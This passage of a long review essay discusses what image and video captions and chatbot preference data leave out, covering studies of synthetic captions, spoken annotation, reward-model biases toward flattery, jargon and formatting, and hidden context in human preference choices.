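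The third type was MM1, a vision-language model from Apple that answers in words. After further training on instructions, the version first trained on the longest synthetic captions alone averaged 58.7 over a set of benchmarks. Adding alt-text to those captions gave 58.2, and alt-text alone gave 57.6. The hybrid did not score highest here, although the differences are small and the model had only 1.2 billion parameters.

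Xu and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the contrast between CLIP and image generators. A generator needs text that describes every detail of the picture, while in the usual tests CLIP only has to pick one name from a long list.

### What model captioners leave out

A captioning model can have reporting bias even though it doesn't get bored or worry about stating the obvious, because it learned from text by people who do. Li and colleagues trained theirs partly on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. Kamath and colleagues had estimated that correct counts are rarer in that data than in COCO captions. Asking such a model to be as descriptive as possible makes its captions longer but doesn't specify what they should include.

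*RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much synthetic captions leave out, using CapsBench, which checks a caption against a list of questions about the image. Captions by Qwen2-VL, a much newer model than BLIP, were right on 42.0% of the questions overall, 48.1% of those about colour and 32.4% of those about relative position. Captions by LLaVA-1.5 were right on only 18.1% of the position questions. Both wrong and missing details lower these scores, but position is again among the weakest points, as it is in human captions.

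RICO looks for gaps in a caption by using an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, to draw an image from the caption alone. GPT-4o then compares this image with the original, describes the differences and revises the caption. If the original shows a red cup to the left of a plate and the new image shows a white cup on the right, the caption probably didn't specify the cup's color or position. The process repeats with the revised caption, and most of the benefit comes from the first two rounds.

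| Captions by Qwen2-VL | All questions | Colour | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.0 | 48.1 | 32.4 |
| After two rounds of RICO | 59.0 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| RICO-Flash | 55.3 | 66.7 | 55.1 |

RICO-Flash is a version that uses less compute because it skips the drawing step. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on pairs of original and revised captions, with the revised one marked as better. Fine-tuning an image generator on RICO-Flash's captions instead of the originals raised its score on a test of detailed prompts from 78.5 to 80.3.

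RICO uses GPT-4o to revise captions, and it improves even the captions GPT-4o wrote itself, raising their score from 49.6 to 57.7. Its gains therefore don't come only from GPT-4o's own ability to write captions. In a separate test on 100 images, one round of RICO also improved captions more than human editors did, because the editors tended to overlook small details.

The comparison still reflects some human judgement about what matters, because Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of eight things to look for, including composition, colour and text in the image. Without this guidance, the overall score dropped from 59.0 to 54.3. On a second benchmark, the score for relations between objects rose only from 2.81 to 2.82, even though the captions covered more objects.

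RICO also tends to miss the details that people find most obvious. If a caption mentions a banana but not its colour, the generator will almost certainly draw a yellow one. The generated picture then matches the original, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the caption omits the colour. The method should work better for a blue cup than for a yellow banana, and it is unlikely to recover the name "Western Kingbird" if the caption already describes the bird well enough to redraw it.

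### Invented details

Longer captions contain more mistakes. Lai and colleagues used a language model to split their synthetic captions into separate claims and a vision-language model to check each claim against the image.

| Synthetic captions | Claims per caption | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.5 | 91.6% |
| Descriptive | 8.1 | 87.3% |
| Dense | 12.2 | 75.7% |

By these figures, a dense caption contains about four more claims than a descriptive one, and nearly half of the extra claims are false (1.9 out of 4.1). This is a rough estimate because the checker also makes mistakes, but it suggests that a captioner prompted for more detail soon starts adding details it can't reliably identify.

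These dense captions still worked best for MM1. They beat LLaVA-1.5's captions by 2.2 points, although LLaVA's had a higher share of correct claims (88.8%). Cheng and colleagues had found that accuracy mattered more than completeness for image generators, but MM1 had a further stage of training that may have corrected some of the errors it had learned.

A prompt can instead push a captioner toward saying less. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) describes another set of a billion new captions, written by a captioner that received each image with its page title and alt-text. The prompt told it not to make things up and, if it couldn't tell something with certainty, to "simply don't say anything about it". This should reduce invented details, but it also makes the captioner leave things out again.

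### Captions that sound alike

Millions of people write alt-text, each with their own interests and vocabulary, while a single model may write all the synthetic captions in a dataset. Yu and colleagues compared the variety of the two by counting distinct three-word sequences in captions for the same 10 million images. The alt-text contained 55 million and BLIP's captions 10 million, although BLIP's captions were only 18% shorter on average. The merged captions contained 71 million, partly because they were twice as long as the alt-text. Lai and colleagues likewise found that alt-text named more distinct things than any type of synthetic caption they tested, including the longest.

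Huangfu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Role-SynthCLIP*, attribute much of this sameness to generic prompts. They had Qwen2.5-VL describe each image in several roles, such as an observer of details, an analyst of composition and an interpreter of context. A smaller model, trained to imitate GPT-5's judgements, then discarded the captions that fitted the image or the role worst. CLIP trained on these captions for a million images averaged 77.0% on matching images and text, compared with 69.5% for an earlier model, Long-CLIP, trained on the same images with other synthetic captions. The new model also used a different training loss, so the roles may not account for the whole gain. It averaged 69.6% accuracy at naming things, slightly below the 70.3% of OpenAI's original CLIP.

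Two of the other roles were a "Narrative Setter", who describes the story an image implies, and an "Emotional Responder". Both could add variety, but they also encourage guesses like the one that described two people looking at each other as a boss scolding an employee.

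## Asking annotators differently: explicit instructions and spoken descriptions

Recaptioning relies on a model that learned from human captions, so it tends to leave out the same things people do. The alternative is to ask people to mention more. Kamath and colleagues tested this by having online workers caption the same 100 COCO photos under four different sets of instructions.

COCO's own instructions don't ask for any particular kind of information, and they tell annotators not to describe what might have happened before or after the photo. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and for PixMo, the dataset collected for Molmo, ask for the number of objects and their positions. Kamath and colleagues wrote the last set, which asks for counting, position, negation and time. Captions needed at least eight words but could be as long as the worker liked. Workers earned $15 an hour for the estimated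 time. Slower workers also got a bonus, but they learned about it only afterwards, so everyone had the usual reason to be brief. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information.

| Information in the caption | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | New, asking for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
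| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People can include negation and time in captions when asked. Kamath and colleagues point out that new instructions wouldn't have helped if these things were simply hard to put into words. Even with the request, about half the captions lacked negation and about half lacked time.

Asking annotators for a particular kind of information mostly increases only that kind. The exception is PixMo's instructions, which led to negation in 12% of captions even though annotators weren't asked for it. One of the PixMo questions is about subtle details, which may have prompted some annotators to notice what was missing.

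The new instructions also produced less spatial language than PixMo's (14% against 21%). With 100 captions in each group, both that gap and the rise from COCO's 8% to 14% could be due to chance. Workers with four things to cover may have given less attention to each. The count also used the same incomplete keyword list as the search of the training data.

Asking annotators about time invites guesses, because a still photo rarely shows what happened before or after. COCO presumably ruled out such guesses for this reason.

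### Longer captions

A simpler instruction is to write more. Kamath and colleagues collected another 50 captions under COCO's instructions, but with a minimum of 50 words. Ten gave a position and 25 gave a count, roughly double the earlier rates. None contained negation or temporal language. The lack of temporal language means little, because COCO's instructions forbid it. The lack of negation is more informative, although a sample of 50 would contain none about a third of the time if the true rate were 2%, as in the shorter captions.

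Extra words can be padding. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, separate a description's length from its specificity. They call one description more specific than another if it is true of fewer possible images. For each of 5,000 COCO photos, they had GPT-4o-mini write two longer versions of a human caption. The verbose version had to keep the same content, while the composite version combined details from all five of the photo's human captions.

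One original caption uses nine words to describe three girls playing a video game together. The verbose version says the same thing in 23 words, with phrases such as "engaged in the activity of". The composite version has 19 words and adds that the girls are young, sitting next to each other and using a Nintendo Wii with wheels.

To measure specificity, Kapur and colleagues used CLIP to score each description against all 5,000 photos and recorded where the right photo ranked. A rank closer to 1 means a more specific description.

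| Description | Average rank of the right photo |
|---|---|
| Original human caption | 26.8 |
| Verbose version | 34.2 |
| Composite version | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini's own description | 7.9 |

Thirty people who compared descriptions of similar length also preferred the composite versions to the verbose ones. When Kapur and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and slightly more specific. Descriptions it wrote under a 200-character limit were less specific than these concise ones, even at the same length.

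This explains why a word minimum can fail, but the details that reporting bias removes don't necessarily make a description more specific. Calling a banana yellow rules out very few photos of bananas, so an annotator who aimed to be specific would still leave the colour out. CLIP is also poor at position and negation, so the ranks would barely reflect either.

### Speaking instead of typing

PixMo's annotators produced much longer descriptions by talking instead of typing. According to *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024), typed captions disappoint because annotators concentrate on a few prominent things, typing long paragraphs is slow, and some people may paste in text from a commercial AI model. Pasted text mattered a great deal to the team because they wanted to build an open model without copying a closed one. A recording showed that a person had described the picture.

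At first, three annotators described each image for at least 60 seconds. Later, the team used one annotator per image and a minimum of 90 seconds, which was more efficient and, they report, just as good. The supplement to *Molmo and PixMo* lists seven questions that the annotators had to answer as they spoke:

- what the image is at first glance
- what objects there are, and how many
- what any text says
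- where the objects are
- what subtle details are noticeable
- what is in the background
- what the style and colours are.

Software transcribed the recordings. A language model that never saw the images then tidied each image's transcript, or combined the transcripts into one caption if there were several. This produced 712,000 captioned images from 1.3 million transcripts. The captions average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO.

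Deitke and colleagues found that people gave far more detail in less time when they spoke. Speech was probably not the only cause, since the annotators also had a minimum time and a list of questions. Localized Narratives, an earlier dataset of spoken descriptions, averages only 37 words per description. In the study of 100 photos, workers mentioned counts and positions more often when given PixMo's questions, even though they typed their answers.

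None of the seven questions covers what is absent from the image, or what happened before or after it. Another part of the PixMo project did record absence. Annotators named something in an image and pointed to every instance of it, and the team also collected about 359,000 queries for things that weren't there. Someone asked to point to the parrots in an image has a reason to mention that there are none, while a caption writer does not.

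Pointing also improved counting. On a test set of photos from PixMo, models that pointed to each object before giving a total scored 86.3%, compared with 80.2% for models that gave only the total. Deitke and colleagues call pointing the key to Molmo's ability to count. This weakens the link that Kamath and colleagues draw between Molmo's good counting and the number words in its training text.

### Captions for video

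Annotators can leave out even more when describing a video, because things move and change. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang et al., 2026) extended the spoken method to 104,000 videos. Annotators described short clips aloud, prompted by questions about how objects and events changed, and then summarised the whole video. The earlier Molmo model captioned individual frames to add small visual details the speakers had missed, and a language model merged everything into one text. The merged captions average 924 words per video.

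Even people who are talking freely and answering questions about change evidently skip much of what is visible in each frame. A model trained only on the human descriptions covered 13.3% of the statements that annotators made about a set of test videos. When the training captions also included the frame descriptions, coverage rose to 25.4%, but the share of the model's own statements that were correct fell from 66.7% to 59.5%. Longer synthetic image captions had involved a similar trade-off.

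Other projects specify the missing information more directly. Annotators for *AVSCap* (2026), which covers sound as well as pictures, must link events with words such as "while", then check their captions against a checklist. For *MotionAtlas* (2026), a model drafts the description and people add what such models routinely omit, mainly the movements of individual parts and precise directions.

The most thorough attempt is by Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. They found that captions in eight widely used video datasets often omitted camera shake, changes of focus and tracking shots. Over a year, they worked with more than 100 professionals, including film-makers and game designers, to write down what a caption should cover. Their specification has five headings (subject, scene, motion, spatial layout and camera) and about 200 precisely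 defined terms. It also requires captions to mention one kind of absence, the lack of a clear subject.

Some of these omissions happen because annotators lack the right term, not because the detail seems obvious. In a dolly zoom, for example, the camera moves while the lens zooms the opposite way, so the background seems to stretch or shrink. One untrained worker noticed this and called it a "weird warping effect". Instructions to be thorough would not have taught the worker the term.

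Experts first label a video with the defined terms, and a model turns the labels into a draft. A trained annotator then writes a critique of what is wrong or missing, and the model revises the draft. The finished captions average 405 words, compared with 110 for those from untrained workers whom the team simply told to describe the subject, background, motion and camera in detail. The drafts were almost as long, at 395 words, but the team's annotators rated them 3.9 out of 5 and the finished captions 5.0. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the same team wrote the rules and trained the raters, but the comparison is another case in which length doesn't indicate quality.

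### Do better captions make better models?

Deitke and colleagues trained versions of Molmo on different captions. The caption score below combines the accuracy of a model's caption for a test image with how much of the image's spoken descriptions the caption covers. The last column is an average over 11 benchmarks.

| Captions used in training | Caption score | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.9 |
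| PixMo, 89,000 images | 49.6 | 75.5 |
| PixMo, 178,000 images | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| PixMo, all 712,000 images | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o captions of the same 712,000 images | 52.9 | 77.5 |
| ShareGPT4V and ShareGPT4o, 158,000 other images | 36.3 | 74.9 |

The spoken captions raised the benchmark average by two points. They made a bigger difference to users, who preferred the version with them in 65% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Adding an earlier round of training on LAION's alt-text did not change the benchmark average.

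But GPT-4o's captions of the same images worked about as well as the human ones, and users slightly preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's captions. For these purposes, having detailed captions of varied images mattered more than who wrote them. None of the 11 benchmarks is devoted to negation or time. The caption score can't reveal those gaps either, because it compares a model with speakers who had answered similar questions, so the model doesn't lose points for omitting something that all the speakers left out.

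Adding the Molmo2 captions to existing academic datasets raised average accuracy on video questions from 62.9% to 65.3%. Cen and colleagues report much larger gains on their own test, which measures how closely a model's wording matches their reference captions. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 3.7 to 12.0 after training on the finished captions, and to 18.2 when the training also included the critiques and comparisons of drafts with finished captions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.1. Training on captions written in the same style as the reference captions gives a model an advantage on this test, so the scores don't show that Qwen3-VL-8B understands video better than Gemini does.

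To isolate the effect of omission, Cen and colleagues used a language model to delete a necessary correction from the critiques before training. The caption score fell from 18.2 to 12.5, close to the 12.1 they got when they put false information into the critiques instead. They also used their best model to recaption about 150,000 professional videos and trained a video generator on the result. This generator followed detailed prompts better than one trained on captions from the original Qwen3-VL.

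Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect enough captions to test whether their instructions would improve a model, so they ran a smaller test on counting. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in the captions their instructions had produced. They fine-tuned a control on the same number of ordinary LLaVA examples.

| Training | Share of counting data | Counting score |
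|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.0% | 49.8 |
| Ordinary LLaVA data | 6.9% | 50.7 |
| LLaVA data with added counting questions | 39.0% | 54.4 |

(In their main results, the same model scores 48.9 without further training.)

The gain over the control is 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 test images, so some of it could be chance. More importantly, the added data came from TallyQA, a set of questions about how many things are in a picture, rather than from captions. The 9,000 added examples were split evenly among the numbers from two to ten, while in the captions people wrote under the new instructions, the count was mostly two. TallyQA's questions also resemble the test much more closely than captions do. The experiment shows that more counting data can help this model count, but not that captions written under the new instructions would do the same. It doesn't cover position, negation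 or time.

### Knowing what to ask for, and paying for it

People can write an instruction about an omission only after they notice it. Kamath and colleagues used linguistic theory to predict what annotators would skip. Cen and colleagues relied on professionals who have to explain a shot to a camera operator before it exists, and so can't assume that anyone has seen it. The specification was built from what these professionals mentioned when describing videos, so it can still omit whatever film-makers take for granted. An open question, such as PixMo's about subtle details, allows for things that nobody thought to list, but annotators still have to decide what is worth saying.

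Kamath and colleagues suggest looking for situations where people would naturally give the missing information. For example, someone checking a holiday cottage against an inventory would not need special instructions to count the chairs and note that there was no kettle.

Elicitation is also expensive. PixMo's 1.3 million transcripts, at a minimum of one minute each, required over 21,000 hours of speech. At the $15 an hour that Kamath and colleagues paid, the speaking time alone would cost about $325,000. A minute of speech for every image in LAION-2B would take 33 million hours and cost $500 million at that rate.

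Specialist captions cost even more. Cen and colleagues' annotators spent about 15 minutes on each video, the same as untrained workers writing much shorter captions from scratch. But that time doesn't seem to include the separate expert labelling, and each new annotator needed between six weeks and three months of paid training. The team ended up with about 20 caption writers from more than 600 applicants. They name training as their largest cost and the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos.

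A small set of good captions can be used to train a captioner that describes many more examples. Cen and colleagues extended their captions to 150,000 videos this way, and Google's RECAP had earlier done something similar for images, starting from only 100 captioned images. The captioner can apply the annotators' habits at little cost, but it will also leave out whatever their instructions omitted.

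## Preference pairs: what a choice between two answers leaves out

Captions contain the annotator's own words, but the preference pairs that developers use to train chatbots record only which of two answers an annotator chose.

### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model gives each answer A a score, r(A). Developers usually fit it with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, among many others, use to turn scores into choices:

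P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An answer should win half the time against one with an equal score, 73% of the time against one that scores one point lower, and 88% of the time against one that scores two points lower. For each pair, the training loss is −ln P(the choice the annotator made), so the loss is large when that choice had a low probability. Training then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's.

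The predicted preferences depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. This is harmless when ranking answers to one prompt, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that it can do harm in tasks that can end early. If a robot earns a reward at every step, adding a constant to each reward can make continuing better than finishing, yet the predicted preferences stay the same.

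A preference pair lacks at least three things that affected the choice or could have done:

- the annotator's reason
- any standard that both answers met, which therefore couldn't decide between them
- what the annotator assumed about the user or the task.

All three resemble omissions in captions, but this comparison rests on argument, not measurement. Misra and colleagues could count the objects that captioners left out because COCO has separate labels for what is in each photo. Nobody has a comparable list of every standard an annotator applied. A search for studies of "reporting bias" in preference data found none that measures it under that name, though researchers have measured several related problems. The cause is also partly different, because a captioner could have written "yellow" and didn't bother, while an annotator who can only press one of two buttons has no way to mention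 anything.

### Choices without reasons

For *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues built software that finds how paired answers tend to differ and estimates how each difference affects the choice. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked. The annotators probably weren't hostile to the subject, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model trained on these choices could learn to score answers lower for discussing sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

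Some datasets do collect reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which annotators explained 44% of their choices. Movva and colleagues checked 5,000 of these explanations against their software's findings. Of these, 60.4% matched at least one of the four differences the software had found in that pair, compared with 33.3% for four differences picked at random from the rest. Choices therefore contain some evidence about reasons, but far from all of it. Written reasons have gaps too, because annotators are unlikely to mention that both answers were in the right language.

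When people choose between two answers without giving a reason, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward the wrong feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took answers to 100 questions and had GPT-4o produce two versions that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the scores of four open reward models.

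The reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the models' choices. In the models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators picked that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may often have come with real expertise in those pairs, and the models had no way to determine whether annotators had preferred the jargon or the expertise. Different people judged the test pairs and labelled the training data, so some of the disagreement may be between annotators.

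Developers can't easily prevent this with instructions, because they have to think of the problem first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that biases such as a liking for flattery often fall outside the criteria anyone would think to give annotators.

### Errors that raters miss

Ratings can also give too little weight to things that matter. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Most of the texts were model outputs, such as summaries and product descriptions. A second group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, a list partly inspired by Grice's maxims. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating.

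Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request had much smaller effects. Raters may not mind such errors much, or may not notice them. Workers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and unreliable marking would make an error seem less important.

A second experiment suggests that this happens in large part because workers don't notice the errors. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or assertively, then checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the workers reported more. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, although this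 can't show which caused the other.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that no method can use choices alone to separate how much annotators value something from how much attention they paid to it and what they pick by default, and that collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help.

### Standards that both answers meet

A different problem arises when annotators notice everything but have nothing to choose between. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as honesty, politeness and length:

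r(A) = w₁f₁(A) + w₂f₂(A) + … + wₙfₙ(A)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁[f₁(A) − f₁(B)] + w₂[f₂(A) − f₂(B)] + … + wₙ[fₙ(A) − fₙ(B)]

Let f₁ be honesty. If the two answers in every pair are equally honest, the first bracket is always zero and w₁ drops out. Setting w₁ to 10, 0 or −10 then predicts every choice equally well, so the data can't determine w₁, however many pairs there are. This is true even if the annotators care most about honesty.

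An invented example shows what can happen when a standard varies only rarely. In 990 of 1,000 pairs, neither answer fabricates a source. In the other ten, one answer does. It is also the longer one, and it wins seven times. The reward model has a feature for honesty, which is 1 for an answer without a fabricated source and 0 for an answer with one, but no feature for length. The 990 pairs have no bearing on the weight of honesty, w. In the other ten, assuming the model sees no further differences, the honest answer should win with probability sigmoid(w). It won three times out of ten, so the best fit is:

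w = ln(0.3 / 0.7) = ln(3/7) ≈ −0.85

The model has learned to penalise honesty. Seven wins out of ten is weak evidence, since ten flips of a fair coin give seven or more heads 17% of the time, but the fitting procedure uses the best estimate however uncertain it is.

If the model also has a feature for being the longer answer, and the longer answer won 792 of the other 990 pairs (80%), the weight on length is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. In the ten pairs, the longer, fabricating answer should then win with probability sigmoid(1.39 − w). Setting that to 0.7 gives w ≈ +0.54. The same ten choices now give honesty a positive weight, because longer answers won less often than usual when they contained a fabrication.

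In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment much like this with formatting. They took a preference dataset, removed every pair that contained lists or bold text, and then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs per format, in which the two answers differed only in formatting.

| Formatted pairs added | Preferred the answer with a list | Preferred the answer with bold text |
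|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

When formatting never varied, the model was neutral about lists and slightly preferred bold. A real reward model starts out as a language model, so it can inherit such preferences. A few hundred pairs, under 1% of the data, were then enough to create a strong preference.

Real datasets have the same gap. In Hosking and colleagues' study, four kinds of error had no measurable effect on ratings, and they were also the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of texts. Two of them were harmful content and bad grammar, which presumably do matter to people. (The type of regression they used also tends to give rare errors a weight of zero.)

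Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared people's values with those expressed in language models' answers, using two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. In their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences were spread widely along both scales, but answers from 21 language models were not. When a model produced four separate answers to an everyday prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time and survival values 30% of the time, so an annotator who wanted either kind of answer usually had none to pick.

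To test whether this prevents learning, they had GPT-4o always choose the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition, and trained models on its choices. The new models beat the original ones at expressing that value only about as often as chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. They then prompted a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the rates for traditional and survival values to 60% and 53%. Fine-tuning on choices among these answers produced win rates of around 70% to 90%. GPT-4o chose by the same rule each time, so the improvement came from the change in the answers.

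Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. Developers can check for missing variation between the answers before paying annotators to choose, which is easier than finding what captioners leave out.

Researchers can also add the missing variation after collecting the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a feature such as jargon, and rewrote the losing answer to include it. Training on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people by 17.1 points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. But for flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The answer with the feature always loses in the added pairs, so training on them can overcorrect a model that didn't overvalue the feature.

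### Hidden context and the Borda count

Annotators rarely know who asked a question, so they have to imagine somebody. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, mood, instructions and assumptions about the user. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that hands people objects, where the hidden context is whether a person is left- or right-handed.

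A reward model has to combine all these contexts into one score per answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited choices between randomly paired answers, standard fitting ranks each answer by its Borda count, which is the average probability that it beats the alternatives.

In another invented example, annotators compare a simple, a standard and a technical answer to "What is inflation?" Six in ten imagine that a child is asking and rank the answers simple, standard, technical. The rest imagine an adult and rank them standard, technical, simple.

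| Answer | Beats simple | Beats standard | Beats technical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Standard | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Technical | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The standard answer gets the highest reward, even though most annotators prefer the simple answer to it. If the developers had left out the technical answer, the simple one would have gotten the highest reward. So the ranking of two answers depends on which other answers annotators compared them with.

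The standard answer is a reasonable compromise here, but the Borda count can also hide a strong need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on users' choices makes it mention the grants less. This saves most users a little time but could cost a few the money they need for college. A choice shows which answer somebody prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited choices can't always reveal which answer is best on average.

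That case is hypothetical, but the researchers also ran an experiment with real data. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators looked for the more helpful answer and others for the less harmful one. The combined data doesn't record which of the two an annotator was looking for. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and on ordinary pairs from the helpfulness data.

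| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer about a quarter of the time, because a harmful answer that does what the user asked can gain more on helpfulness than it loses on harmlessness. The experiment shows the effect of merging two sets of instructions, but it doesn't measure the effect of annotators' assumptions about users, which nobody recorded.

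Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together. Developers can therefore use a wide range as a sign that something is missing, but not to identify what it is. In another version, judging answers by the bottom of their range cut the share of harmful answers preferred from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing agreement on helpfulness.

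Differences between annotators are easier to measure than their assumptions, provided the dataset records who made each choice. In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators generally chose answers with bullet points over answers in paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A single reward model would treat those people's choices as noise.

### Rewarding the familiar

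Captions tend to over-report the unusual, but preferences may have the opposite bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour typical text, because people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as:

r(A) = true usefulness + α × ln(probability of A under the base model) + noise

The base model is a language model that has not been trained on preferences, and its probabilities are used as an estimate of how typical a text is. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

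To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, with an α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, both with a margin of 0.07. Some of this preference may be justified, because equally correct answers can differ in usefulness and typical wording may be clearer.

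Training can then amplify the preference. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Verbalized Sampling* derives the chatbot's best strategy when several answers are equally useful, which is to raise each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model writing stories makes bananas yellow 90% of the time and green 10% of the time, and the power is 3. After training, the bananas are yellow 99.9% of the time. Captions have the opposite effect, making green bananas seem too common.

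The measured values of α don't show how large this effect is in practice, because the researchers estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. The loss of variety also isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the human text they are meant to match, depending on the model and dataset. It also cites work showing that some models lose most of their variety before preference training, while learning to imitate example answers. Annotators' preference for typical answers can't explain that loss unless the people who wrote the examples shared that preference.

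## Recovering unstated criteria: added context, written rubrics and inference from behaviour

Preference pairs alone can't show what annotators cared about, so developers need another source to find out. They can state the context in which someone will use the answer, write down the criteria for a good one, or infer what people want from their existing behaviour.

### Stating the context

Two annotators who compare the same pair of answers agree only about 65% of the time. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, see this as a sign of hidden context, such as whether the person asking a medical question is a doctor. They suggest settling the context first and judging the answers second, which splits the possible error in two. Let D(c) be how much better answer A is than answer B in the true context c, and M(c) a model's estimate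 of that difference. If the model has to work with a guessed context g, then:

|D(c) − M(g)| ≤ |D(c) − M(c)| + |M(c) − M(g)|

The first term on the right is small if the model judges well when given the context. The second is small if the guess is right, or wrong in a way that doesn't matter.

To measure the first term, Pitis and colleagues needed pairs of answers in which the context alone determines which is better. They took 42,000 prompts with no single correct answer and had GPT-4 Turbo write two criteria and two answers for each, so that each answer would be better under a different criterion. GPT-4 Turbo then turned each criterion into a scenario that implied it without stating it. It also checked the examples and rejected doubtful ones, which left 11,167 prompts. One is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. In one scenario the writer is a student taking a nutrition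 class, and the matching answer covers vitamin C and the history of the dish. In the other she is entering a business competition, and the matching answer covers sales.

The table shows how often models picked the right answer.

| Judge | No context | Criterion stated | Scenario described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
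| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral reward model 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same reward model, fine-tuned | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 examples) | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Scores without context are close to 50% by design. Before fine-tuning, the models scored roughly 10 to 15 points lower when they had to infer from the scenario what mattered. Fine-tuning nearly closed that gap, but the test examples were made in the same way as the training examples. On a separate dataset, whose contexts came from other researchers, fine-tuning raised the reward model's score from 67.9% to 78.7%.

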